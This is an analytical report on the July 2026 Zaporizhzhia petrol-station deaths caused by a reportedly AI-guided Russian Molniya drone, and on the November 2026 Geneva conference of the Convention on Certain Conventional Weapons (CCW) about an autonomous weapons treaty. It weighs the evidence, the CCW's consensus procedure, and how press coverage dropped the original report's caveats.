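# The Zaporizhzhia autonomous drone deaths and the November 2026 Geneva talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

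## What was the November 2026 meeting in Geneva, and how does it take decisions?

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. In August the New York Times reported that the drone had picked its final target without a human. From 16 to 21 November the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules.

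### A treaty in separate parts

The CCW is a framework treaty. The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1981), which opened for signature that April, has eleven articles, mostly on joining, leaving and changing the treaty. The weapons bans are all in its protocols, legally binding agreements that each deal with one kind of weapon or harm. Protocol I, which is one sentence long, bans weapons that injure mainly through fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body.

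The convention has five protocols. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, gives the number of states that had accepted each by July 2023. The convention itself had 126 parties then and has 128 now.

| Protocol | Subject | Adopted | Parties, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | 1980 | 119 |
| II, as amended | Mines, booby traps and similar devices | 1980, amended 1996 | 106 |
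| III | Incendiary weapons | 1980 | 115 |
| IV | Blinding laser weapons | 1995 | 109 |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | 2003 | 97 |

The numbers differ because each state chooses which protocols to accept. It must accept at least two when it joins the CCW, and it can add others later. Singapore joined with Protocols I, III and IV, according to *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023), an account of the 2023 meeting for the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. The United States ratified the protocols on incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and unexploded ordnance only in January 2009, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster.

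A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and only for those states. If the CCW's members adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons, Russia could stay out, and the protocol would not bind Russian forces. If Ukraine joined, Article 7 would bind it toward other states that had joined, but not toward Russia unless Russia also accepted and applied the rules.

Even for its members, the CCW has no system for verifying compliance and no formal process for settling complaints, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. A state can leave with a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year runs out, it keeps its obligations until the war ends.

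### Has the CCW really made no new law in thirty years?

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report from the meeting, repeats the claim that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years.

That is wrong as worded. The members adopted Protocol V in 2003, and it is as legally binding as the other four protocols.

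It is true, though, that by November 2026 the CCW's members had agreed no new limits on the use of any weapon for about thirty and a half years. They last did so on 3 May 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines, and they last banned a whole category of weapon in 1995, with the protocol on blinding lasers. (An amendment of 2001 extended existing rules to civil wars.) Protocol V deals with what fighting leaves behind, such as unexploded shells and abandoned ammunition. Its members must clear these remnants, record where they used explosives, protect civilians and help victims, but the protocol does not forbid anyone to use a weapon. The political scientist Elvira Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, calls it fairly weak, because the country where the munitions lie must clear them, rather than whoever fired them.

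### How one state can stop a decision

The CCW works by consensus, so its members adopt a decision only when no state party objects. A state need not vote in favour or speak. At the preparatory meeting for the conference, for example, the Swiss ambassador in the chair asked whether the committee wished to confirm its rules of procedure, saw no objection and declared the matter decided, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, 2026).

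A single delegation can use its veto over who may speak and whether a formal meeting takes place, as well as over the text of treaties. In the same transcript, before the chair put that question, Russia's delegate said that Russia would confirm the rules on the understanding that non-governmental bodies could speak only on their own specialities and could make no accusations against states parties. If they ignored this, the delegate said, the confirmation would be void. These bodies attend as observers, a category that also includes the EU, the Red Cross and states outside the treaty, and observers have no part in decisions. Russia had pressed the point for years. In November 2023 it objected to their participation, at least 22 delegations defended the established practice, and after a full day of debate the members gave up and held the whole annual meeting informally. *CCW Meeting Made Informal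 Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that they did so again a year later.

The CCW's members treat the absence of objection as the standard for adopting new protocols, although neither Article 8, which governs adoption, nor the rules of procedure use the word "consensus". Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, explained the position on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) shortly before an earlier review conference. Under Article 8, members adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and the rules of procedure refer back to that article. Governments adopted the convention itself in 1980 without a vote, so members apply the same standard to everything that follows.

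That precedent is weaker than it looks. According to Rosert, the delegates in 1980 did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Rosert adds that the UN's legal office took up the question in 1995 and concluded that this non-decision created no rule for later meetings and that the members were free to choose another procedure. Rosert recommends that they aim for consensus and fall back on a two-thirds majority.

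Caughley makes a narrower argument. He accepts that a new protocol needs consensus but doubts that lesser decisions do. The difference matters for November 2026 because the members were deciding whether to start negotiating a protocol, not whether to adopt a finished one. On Caughley's reading, the legal case for a veto is weakest for that kind of decision. But custom has mattered more than the legal case, and the conference ran by consensus like the others before it.

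There is a good argument for deciding by consensus. States are more likely to obey rules that all of them have accepted, as Rosert grants, and limits on autonomous weapons would achieve little if the armies that build such weapons ignored them. But the argument is weaker in the CCW than elsewhere, because a state that lets a protocol pass can still decline to join it. Consensus allows any one of the main military powers to stop willing states from making a protocol inside the CCW, without guaranteeing that those powers will join the protocols that pass.

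### From the first talks to the 2026 conference

The November meeting was the seventh review conference. The parties hold one roughly every five years, as the first review conference recommended in 1996, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). One committee reviews the existing protocols and another considers proposals for new ones. Between review conferences, the parties meet once a year. Either kind of meeting can issue a mandate, a decision that sets what a group of states will work on, for how long and toward what result.

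At their annual meeting in 2013, the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met in Geneva for four days in 2014. No army was then using autonomous weapons in a conflict, and the aim, according to UN Geneva's *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*, was to have rules in place before the technology arrived. The CCW had done this once before with blinding lasers, which UNODA cites as a weapon that states banned before anyone used it.

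For three years states met informally, and the chairs issued reports on their own responsibility, so no government had endorsed them. The Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. Despite its title, it is a negotiating body of states, and every party to the CCW can attend. In 2018 and 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, reaffirming that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions. States already agreed on this, and the principles left open whether existing law was enough.

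Supporters of a treaty hoped that the sixth review conference, in December 2021, would open negotiations. By then 68 countries were calling for a legal instrument, according to *Geneva*, a campaign statement by Amnesty International UK. The governments agreed only to keep talking, according to *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021), a Reuters report in Al Arabiya. Amnesty blames the failure mainly on opposition from Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch (2021), which also campaigns for a treaty, said a few countries had used consensus to hold up the rest.

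In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. That November the CCW's members gave the expert group a new mandate, which they had negotiated behind closed doors and partly after hours. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are parts of a possible agreement, such as a definition or a list of prohibitions, and fall short of a draft treaty. Because the mandate left the instrument's nature open, it could turn out to be a treaty or a political declaration. Varella and Acheson, who want a treaty, thought the wording gave an illusion of movement toward negotiations.

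The group met for ten days a year. The members had encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's working text. *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) lists France, Germany and Pakistan among the supporters, so support was not limited to states with small armies.

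The institution around the expert group was functioning less well. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and set the dates of the review conference, but did not choose a president for it. The conference was scheduled for 16–20 November 2026 and ran over into Saturday morning. The Eastern European states had given up their turn to nominate a president. The turn passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, which offered no candidate, and the parties did not settle on the Swiss ambassador until 24 June 2026. In early September the expert group adopted its report and sent it to the conference.

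Guterres and Spoljaric asked in 2023 for a treaty to be finished by 2026. But in her message to the preparatory meeting, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, asked states to use the conference to move to negotiations. Even the best result available in November would not have produced a treaty by the original deadline.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

UN Geneva reported in 2025 that governments had still not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon after eleven years of talks. This report uses the term for a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own once someone has activated it. The definition depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

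With a remotely piloted drone, a soldier watches video from its camera, finds a truck and steers the drone into it. With last-stage lock-on, the soldier still finds the truck and marks it on the screen, but machine vision steers the drone for the final stretch, which helps if jamming cuts the radio link. With an autonomous drone, the crew sends it to a stretch of road with an instruction to attack military vehicles, and the drone finds and hits a truck that nobody in the crew has seen.

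News reports often draw the line elsewhere. The 2021 Reuters text describes ordinary drones as semi-autonomous and says that fully autonomous weapons have no human-operated "kill switch". This test is less useful because a drone could have an abort button and still choose its own target, and the button would matter only if someone was watching and had time to press it. Weapons that go off without a human decision at that moment are not new. Protocol II, from 1980, defines a mine as a munition designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. But a mine stays where someone put it and cannot distinguish a truck from a bus, while an autonomous drone searches for targets, and the safety of people near it depends on how well its software can make that distinction.

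None of this is easy to see from outside, because in all three cases a witness at the roadside would see a drone turn toward the truck and hit it.

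## What happened in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and did a machine choose the target?

A machine probably chose the target, but only in a narrow sense. People chose the petrol station, and the drone carried software for choosing what to hit there. Ukrainian investigators have good evidence that the drone carried this software but little evidence of what happened in its last seconds, and outsiders have confirmed only part of their account.

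### The strike

Officials first described the attack as an ordinary drone strike. Ivan Fedorov, the governor of the Zaporizhzhia region, said a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station and damaged cars nearby. He reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, according to Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. The article does not mention artificial intelligence.

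Seven weeks later the New York Times put the number of dead at three and gave a different account of the drone, reporting that an experimental AI system had guided it without a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) named the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

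The drone did not reach its target. Kramer writes that it crashed into a wall while trying to navigate toward the station. It failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a summary of the Times investigation. The governor had said that the drone hit the station's grounds. The later account deserves more weight because it draws on people who examined the wreckage.

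Russia had been attacking petrol stations for weeks. In June a drone injured an employee at another station in Zaporizhzhia and set its liquefied gas tanks on fire, according to UNN's *Two people killed and three injured in an airstrike in Zaporizhzhia region*. The governor of the north-eastern region of Sumy counted 13 attacks on petrol stations there that month and said Russia wanted to cut off fuel, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 6, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026). Local air defence officials told the Times that Russia was testing its autonomous drones on petrol stations and military recruitment centres. Kramer found no clear reason for choosing these targets, but the campaign against fuel supplies would explain the petrol stations.

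### How the drone works

The drone was a Molniya ("lightning"), a small fixed-wing aircraft of plywood and foam that carries explosives and destroys itself on impact. Volunteers first built it in garages, and the Russian state then paid for mass production. The first model cost about $300 and could fly 30 to 40 kilometres, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

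A human pilot flies an ordinary Molniya, and software locks onto the target in the last stage of flight. The software detects contrast and movement and cannot tell a tank from a tractor. StateWatch's *“Molniya” with AI* (2025) describes it as a video tracker that its makers market as artificial intelligence.

The new version has no pilot. Investigators believe that an attack goes like this:

1. Before launch, the crew programs a destination, such as a particular petrol station, and loads images of the terrain into the drone's computer.
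2. In flight, the computer uses the camera and the stored images to track landmarks and stay on course. It needs neither a satellite signal nor a radio link, so Ukrainian jammers have nothing to disrupt.
3. Near the destination, image-recognition software searches the camera's view for kinds of object that it has learned to recognise, such as propane tanks.
4. The software picks one of these objects and steers the drone into it.

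The computer is a Jetson Orin, a palm-sized module from the American chip company Nvidia, priced at $249 according to TechSpot. Developers train recognition software by feeding it thousands of labelled images until it can identify new examples. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times that this drone's developers had trained it in virtual reality. Because the software derives its own rules from the images, nobody can fully predict what it will identify as a propane tank.

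Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, gives a simpler example in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). An operator can show such a drone what a warehouse looks like, send it in a certain direction and have it attack the first warehouse it detects.

In Zaporizhzhia the software had less to decide than in that example. Russian crews had picked the city, the station and the kind of object, so the software only had to choose among the few tanks there. The claim that AI guided the drone "entirely" is fair for the flight but overstates its role in choosing the target. The drone still counts as an autonomous weapon, because the software was meant to select the object after launch. One could argue, though, that the real target was the station, which a person selected. Whether the proposed rules would have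 covered such a drone depends partly on whether the target was the tank or the station.

### What the evidence proves

Three simpler explanations for the strike are that a pilot controlled the drone by radio, that a pilot controlled it through a fibre-optic cable, and that the crew entered a fixed aim point before launch.

The evidence against a radio pilot is strong. Investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator on the drones they examined. The fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The first finding comes from the wreckage and the second from monitoring the flight, so an error in one would not undermine the other. Together they also count against ordinary lock-on, because the pilot needs to see the video to mark a target.

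Neither finding rules out that a pilot controlled the drones through a cable. Some drones trail a long glass fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so they also give off no radio signal. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), Beskrestnov said in July that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya. But the same article describes an autonomous Molniya that Ukrainian crews shot down over Zaporizhzhia within days of the strike, and that drone carried only a camera and a computer. None of the accounts of the recovered drones mentions a cable, and investigators are unlikely to have missed one because the drones were largely intact.

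A fixed aim point is harder to rule out. The Nvidia module gives a drone enough computing power to recognise objects, but its presence does not prove that the drone picks its own targets. Bondar told the Times that the module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but Russia also uses it for other jobs. An analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* described it as a homing device for the final approach. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile in August.

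The terrain images have the same weakness. Ukrainian officials said that the module was not encrypted, so they could view the images stored on it. The drone could have used these images to find the petrol station without a pilot or satellite navigation. But it could have done so by flying to a stored location and diving, without choosing a target itself.

The best evidence that a machine chose the target is the drone's code. Officials said they could read in it which types of object the developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone flying to a fixed point would not need such a list. The code alone does not rule out a piloted drone, because recognition software can also suggest targets for a person to approve, but these drones had no link through which a person could do so.

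### Did the software choose anything that day?

The drone's actions on 6 July are less certain than its capabilities, because it hit a wall. If it had flown past a row of parked cars and into a propane tank, the impact would have been some evidence of a choice. Kramer writes that it chose its exact target, "most likely propane tanks". The "most likely" suggests that the experts and officials inferred the target from the drone's training.

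The drone may have hit the building and killed the three people while it was still following landmarks toward the station, before its software had chosen a target. Or it may already have found a tank and turned toward it without detecting the wall in between. A log of the software's last detections would show which happened, but the published accounts mention only terrain images and code.

The software did not pick out Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii in either case. They died because the drone failed to get past a building on its way to a different target. Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike." That reasonably describes what Russia built the drone to do, but it doesn't mean that a machine decided to kill these three people.

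The strike is weak evidence on whether autonomous drones are more dangerous to civilians than piloted ones. A human pilot might have seen the wall, or the people below it, and turned away. But pilots crash too, and a Russian pilot with orders to hit a petrol station might have killed the same people or more.

### How far can outsiders check the account?

Nearly everything known about the fatal drone comes from Ukrainian officers, forensic investigators and drone specialists. Ukraine is at war with the country it accuses, and its officials control the wreckage.

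Officials showed Times reporters debris from two other AI drones, which had not exploded, and the reporters photographed the computer modules inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. This is the strongest independent check in the story, but it covers only the hardware of those two drones, neither of which killed anyone. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article.

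The accounts also differ on where the readable data came from. Kramer refers to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", and Tom's Hardware writes that investigators recovered unencrypted modules both from this attack and from intact test drones. The Insider mentions only modules from "other Russian drones". Kramer's is the original report, so it is the better source. But if most of the code came from the intact drones, the conclusion about the fatal one would also require assuming that it was the same model with the same software. That is likely, since the whole group was radio-silent.

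According to Beskrestnov, the Molniya that Ukrainian crews shot down in July had a circuit meant to blow it up when someone opened the top cover. Its builders evidently worried about capture, so it is odd that the builders of these drones left the data unencrypted, as officials say they did. Carelessness could explain this on a cheap experimental weapon, but the discrepancy means an outside examination of a module would be especially valuable.

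The timing supports Ukraine's account. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reports that on 3 July, three days before the strike, Beskrestnov wrote on Facebook that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia. He had earlier described a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna, but said then only that such drones might soon become fully autonomous. So Ukrainian specialists did not invent the autonomous Molniya to explain the deaths, and they had grown more confident as more drones turned up. Beskrestnov was also warning people that radio detectors would no longer alert them to an approaching drone, and a false warning would have worked against Ukraine's interests.

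But Ukrainian officers have made bold claims about this computer before. In 2025 Major General Vladyslav Klochkov said another drone that carried it, the Shahed MS001, "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Other Ukrainian reporting on an AI-equipped Shahed described the same module as a seeker for the last part of the flight. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote that June that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets.

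Bondar's study is the most useful outside assessment of what Russia could build by 2026. Bondar concludes that Russia had "likely" already fielded one fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who took apart V2Us from October and November 2025 found a Jetson Orin and image-recognition software but no modem or other means of communication. Because that combination was already in service, moving it to the cheaper Molniya would have been a modest step. Bondar is also sceptical of claims with thin evidence, such as a Russian manufacturer's suggestion that its Lancet drones had steered themselves into moving boats. The flight paths on video looked like those of a human pilot.

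But the study relies heavily on Ukrainian examinations of captured drones, and Bondar is also the main outside expert in the Times article, so the study and the article should not count as separate confirmations.

Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Nvidia commented only on its modules and took no position on who or what had chosen the target. It told Gizmodo that the modules are consumer goods for students, developers and start-ups, that it cannot track them after a sale, and that it will act if a customer breaks American export rules. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but resellers offer them widely.

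### Was it the first such killing?

Bondar told the Times that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with self-targeting AI had killed civilians. The claim is limited to documented cases, Russian drones and civilian deaths, but some retellings dropped one of these limits. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) called these the first deaths that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, a claim that also covers soldiers. Nobody could know whether they were the first of any kind, because an autonomous drone that kills soldiers in a trench may leave little to examine.

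An earlier possible case of autonomous killing involved the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, in Libya in 2020. United Nations experts reported that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had attacked retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, and that crews had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link. In *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine*, Marton, who teaches international relations in Budapest, quotes the passage and defends it against specialists, including Ulrike Franke, who denied that this was really autonomous killing. He argues that a weapon can be autonomous without being conscious, and that a drone that finds its own target qualifies.

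Marton is right about the concept, but the word "or" in the passage leaves it unclear which kind of weapon hit the convoys and soldiers. The passage also does not attribute any death to a Kargu-2 acting alone. It shows that autonomous weapons were probably in use in Libya six years before Zaporizhzhia, but not that one killed anyone.

Ukraine may have killed soldiers with autonomous drones in 2024. In June 2026 New Scientist reported that a Ukrainian drone manufacturer had confirmed a battlefield test near Bakhmut. The makers sent ten quadcopters toward the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). If the report is accurate, those drones had a much wider range of targets, including people, than the Molniya in the Zaporizhzhia strike, which was looking for one kind of object at one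 address.

The evidence for it is thinner than for Zaporizhzhia, where there are at least photographs of the hardware and a description of the code. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes. Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know, but a developer also has a commercial interest in a reputation for advanced weapons. Marton adds that Ukraine had reportedly used similar drones in 2023 against vehicles that may have had people inside.

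Bondar's own study may contradict her claim. It states that Russia kept deploying the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", and it describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven of these drones detected a cluster of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and then attacked. If that attack killed anyone, Zaporizhzhia was not the first case, even with all three qualifications.

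There are two ways to reconcile the statements. First, "casualties" includes the wounded, and the study reports no deaths from the attack. Second, the study notes that V2Us captured in June and July 2025 still carried mobile network modems. The drones in the May incident may have had them too, in which case an operator could have been involved. That doubt no longer applies to the newer V2Us from late 2025 onwards. According to Gwara Media, Russian forces used AI-driven V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, two months before the Zaporizhzhia strike.

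Bondar's wording is therefore defensible, but only just, and only because it includes the word "documented". The Zaporizhzhia deaths are the best-documented case so far of an autonomous weapon killing civilians, but it would be a mistake to treat them as the first time such a weapon killed anyone.

### Ukraine's own trials

Ukraine is developing the same kind of weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the Times in late July that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system. (He is not the regional governor of the same surname.) Meduza reports that the tests took place in Russian-annexed Crimea, that the drones selected their own targets, and that no deaths from these attacks had come to light.

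This is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official position. According to Small Wars Journal, the country officially does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it has backed UN resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. The Crimean tests and the one that Kokhanovskyy describes were attacks on a real enemy, which would weaken any government defence that testing a weapon is not the same as fielding it.

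Beskrestnov thinks the main difference between the two sides is scale. He says that Ukraine began using AI to search for targets earlier than Russia and has prototypes of autonomous drones, but that Russia put the technology on its cheapest drone and spread it along the whole front. He believes Ukraine has no drone cheap enough to do the same.

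## How were the deaths invoked before the Geneva meeting?

From late August until the conference opened on 16 November, journalists, academics and campaigners cited the deaths in Zaporizhzhia as a reason to regulate autonomous weapons. The strike was good evidence that such weapons exist, but weaker evidence that they leave nobody to blame. Several writers left out the doubts in the original report.

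On 24 October 2026, for example, the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times published an explainer titled *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. It reported that no treaty yet covered such weapons and that 128 countries would meet in Geneva the next month to decide whether to negotiate one.

The claim about the drone is only partly right. According to Kramer's investigation for the New York Times, people picked the petrol station, and the drone chose only an object there, probably propane tanks. The Indian headline does not mention tanks, so a reader could easily think the drone had chosen the three people.

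The claim about the law is true if it means that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but general rules still apply to them. An August essay on the Northern Irish blog Slugger O'Toole (2026) cites Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks and attacks directed at civilians, whatever the weapon.

The claim about the meeting is accurate. Le Poidevin also gave the number of parties as 128 in a September report for Reuters. That number is a poor guide to the chances of a treaty, because a single objection could stop a decision.

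### How the caveats fell away

The first summaries of the Times investigation were fairly careful. Ruberry attributed the conclusion about the drone to experts. Kruta's article for the American site The Daily Wire, *Drone Guided Fully By AI Kills Three Civilians*, explained that people programmed a general target, such as a building or a petrol station, and that the AI was supposed to refine it once the drone was close. This is the most important qualification in the story, but the article's title omits it.

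In early September, while government experts were meeting in Geneva, Asia Times republished an academic commentary that connected the strike with their talks. The commentary credited the Times for the facts but said the drone used AI to decide "where and when to strike". The Russian crew had decided where to strike, except for which object to hit at the petrol station.

Staples (2026) gave one of the better accounts in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, a newsletter for the Canadian peace group PeaceQuest. He wrote that the drone had missed the tanks and hit a wall, and said only that it "seems" to have acted alone. But he also suggested that nobody had documented a fully autonomous weapon picking its own target earlier in the war. That goes further than Bondar's claim, which covered only Russian drones and civilian deaths, and it conflicts with the reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut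 in 2024.

Five days later, Help Net Security published *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece by the security executive Matthew Rosenquist. Its summary omits the caveats and states without attribution that "A Russian drone's AI picked its own target."

Some caution returned in October, but about the wrong fact. In *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, an explainer for Outlook India, Singh (2026) wrote that "a reported Russian drone strike" had raised fresh concerns about weapons that select their own targets. The regional governor had announced the strike in July, and nobody seriously doubted it. Readers could not tell from "reported" that the uncertainty was about what the software did.

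Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) made the strongest claim three days before the conference. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, he wrote that autonomous drones had already killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine and three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. For the civilian deaths, he linked to a Guardian war briefing from 12 September instead of the Times investigation. He was more open about his evidence for the soldiers' deaths, naming the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as the source for the claim that AI had identified the targets near Bakhmut. He wrote that this was "probably" the first such killing. The evidence for Zaporizhzhia is stronger, but his readers could not tell that most of it came from Ukrainian officials.

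### A second strike in September?

One report seems to have given the strike a different date. The news agency AFP published a preview of the conference on 14 November, which France 24 carried and Al-Monitor ran as *'A moral red line'?* (2026). According to Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, France 24 placed the attack on the petrol station in September, while the American news site Common Dreams placed it in July.

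This is probably an error, not a second event. The Times published its investigation in August, so the strike it described cannot have happened in September. Semblen treats the two reports as accounts of one attack, with the same city, kind of target and number of dead. A writer could easily have confused the date of the attack with the date of a later article, such as the Guardian briefing. Semblen's software could also have misread the AFP text. A second attack is possible, since Russia had been hitting petrol stations for months, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if another one also involved an AI-guided drone and killed three people.

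The deaths do not seem to have dominated reporting of the conference. Semblen's comparison covers 47 articles and posts from 30 sources, published from 12 November onward, and its summary cites only Common Dreams, France 24 and Al-Monitor in the entry on the strike. Other sources may also have mentioned it, because the summary gives examples and not a full count.

### Proof that the weapons exist

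Supporters of a treaty had spent years warning about weapons that no army was yet known to use, and the strike gave them an actual case to cite. *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a joint push for a treaty by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots. It quoted an Amnesty programme director as saying on 12 November that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat".

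The case supports the argument that these weapons exist well, because the argument requires only that Russia built and launched a drone that could choose an object for itself. The code that Ukrainian officials say they read is evidence of that, even if the fatal drone crashed before its software had chosen anything. The missing caveats therefore mattered least for this argument, although readers still needed to know who had examined the code.

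But not everyone accepted that the threshold had been crossed. On the opening day, NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that some experts warned the world was "just months away" from such weapons. After the conference, NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described humans as still in control "for now" and referred to semi-autonomous drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

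Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an autonomous attack. Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, told AFP that AI-enhanced drones could now select and attack a target "that was not predetermined". In Zaporizhzhia, people had chosen the petrol station in advance, but not the tank. NPR's reporter was also writing about machines that decide to kill, whereas the Molniya was looking for tanks. On a strict reading, the strike was not yet what campaigners feared. But that reading is much harder to apply to Bakhmut, where Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "we know everything will be dead".

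### The argument from urgency

Most writers who cited the deaths wanted governments to act quickly. Rosenquist called for rules before civilian deaths "become normalized", and Castellanos-Jankiewicz warned that many more people could die as arms companies added AI to their products. Staples pointed out that developers had trained this drone on infrastructure and that nothing prevented them from training the next one on people.

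Staples's extrapolation from tanks to people is technically plausible, since a developer could train the same kind of software on pictures of people. But one strike cannot show how fast the weapons are spreading. The Molniya's low price and Beskrestnov's warning that Russia was using autonomous versions "en masse" are more relevant to that question, and would be equally relevant if the drone had hit no one.

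The deaths also complicate another argument for acting quickly. In an August paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states to act early, as they had with blinding lasers, warning that the risks would be far harder to contain once armies had deployed autonomous weapons widely. If Beskrestnov was right about Russia, wide deployment was already starting in July, and the chance for a purely preventive ban was shrinking.

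A treaty could still be worthwhile. The ICRC's paper also lists the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which governments agreed after armies had used both for decades. But those bans are a precedent for giving up weapons that armies already own, which is politically harder than renouncing something new. The Zaporizhzhia deaths may be a reason to hurry, but they also make a treaty look harder to achieve.

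### The argument from accountability

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also used the killings to make a legal argument. He wrote that international law governs human decisions, but that many AI weapons are "black boxes" whose behaviour depends on countless signals from their surroundings. He wanted rules that cover more than what any individual intended.

Zaporizhzhia is a poor example of this worry, though the worry is reasonable in general. People chose a petrol station in a city, loaded a drone with explosives and launched it. If that attack was unlawful, a court could in principle try the people who ordered it without establishing what the software did. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the commander remains accountable for the use of force because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

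There might be nobody to punish if the attack on the station was lawful and an unforeseeable software failure caused the deaths. But an ordinary missile with a faulty sensor could have hit the same wall and raised the same problem. A drone that searched a wide area and mistook a bus for a military truck would be a stronger example, because the machine would have made the judgement that the law requires of people.

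### Did officials cite the strike?

The UN and the Red Cross had an opportunity to mention the deaths on 25 August, the day after the Times report, when they renewed their joint appeal for bans and restrictions and warned that "the risks have intensified." According to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), an Associated Press report, the two organisations had not confirmed the use of such weapons on the battlefield.

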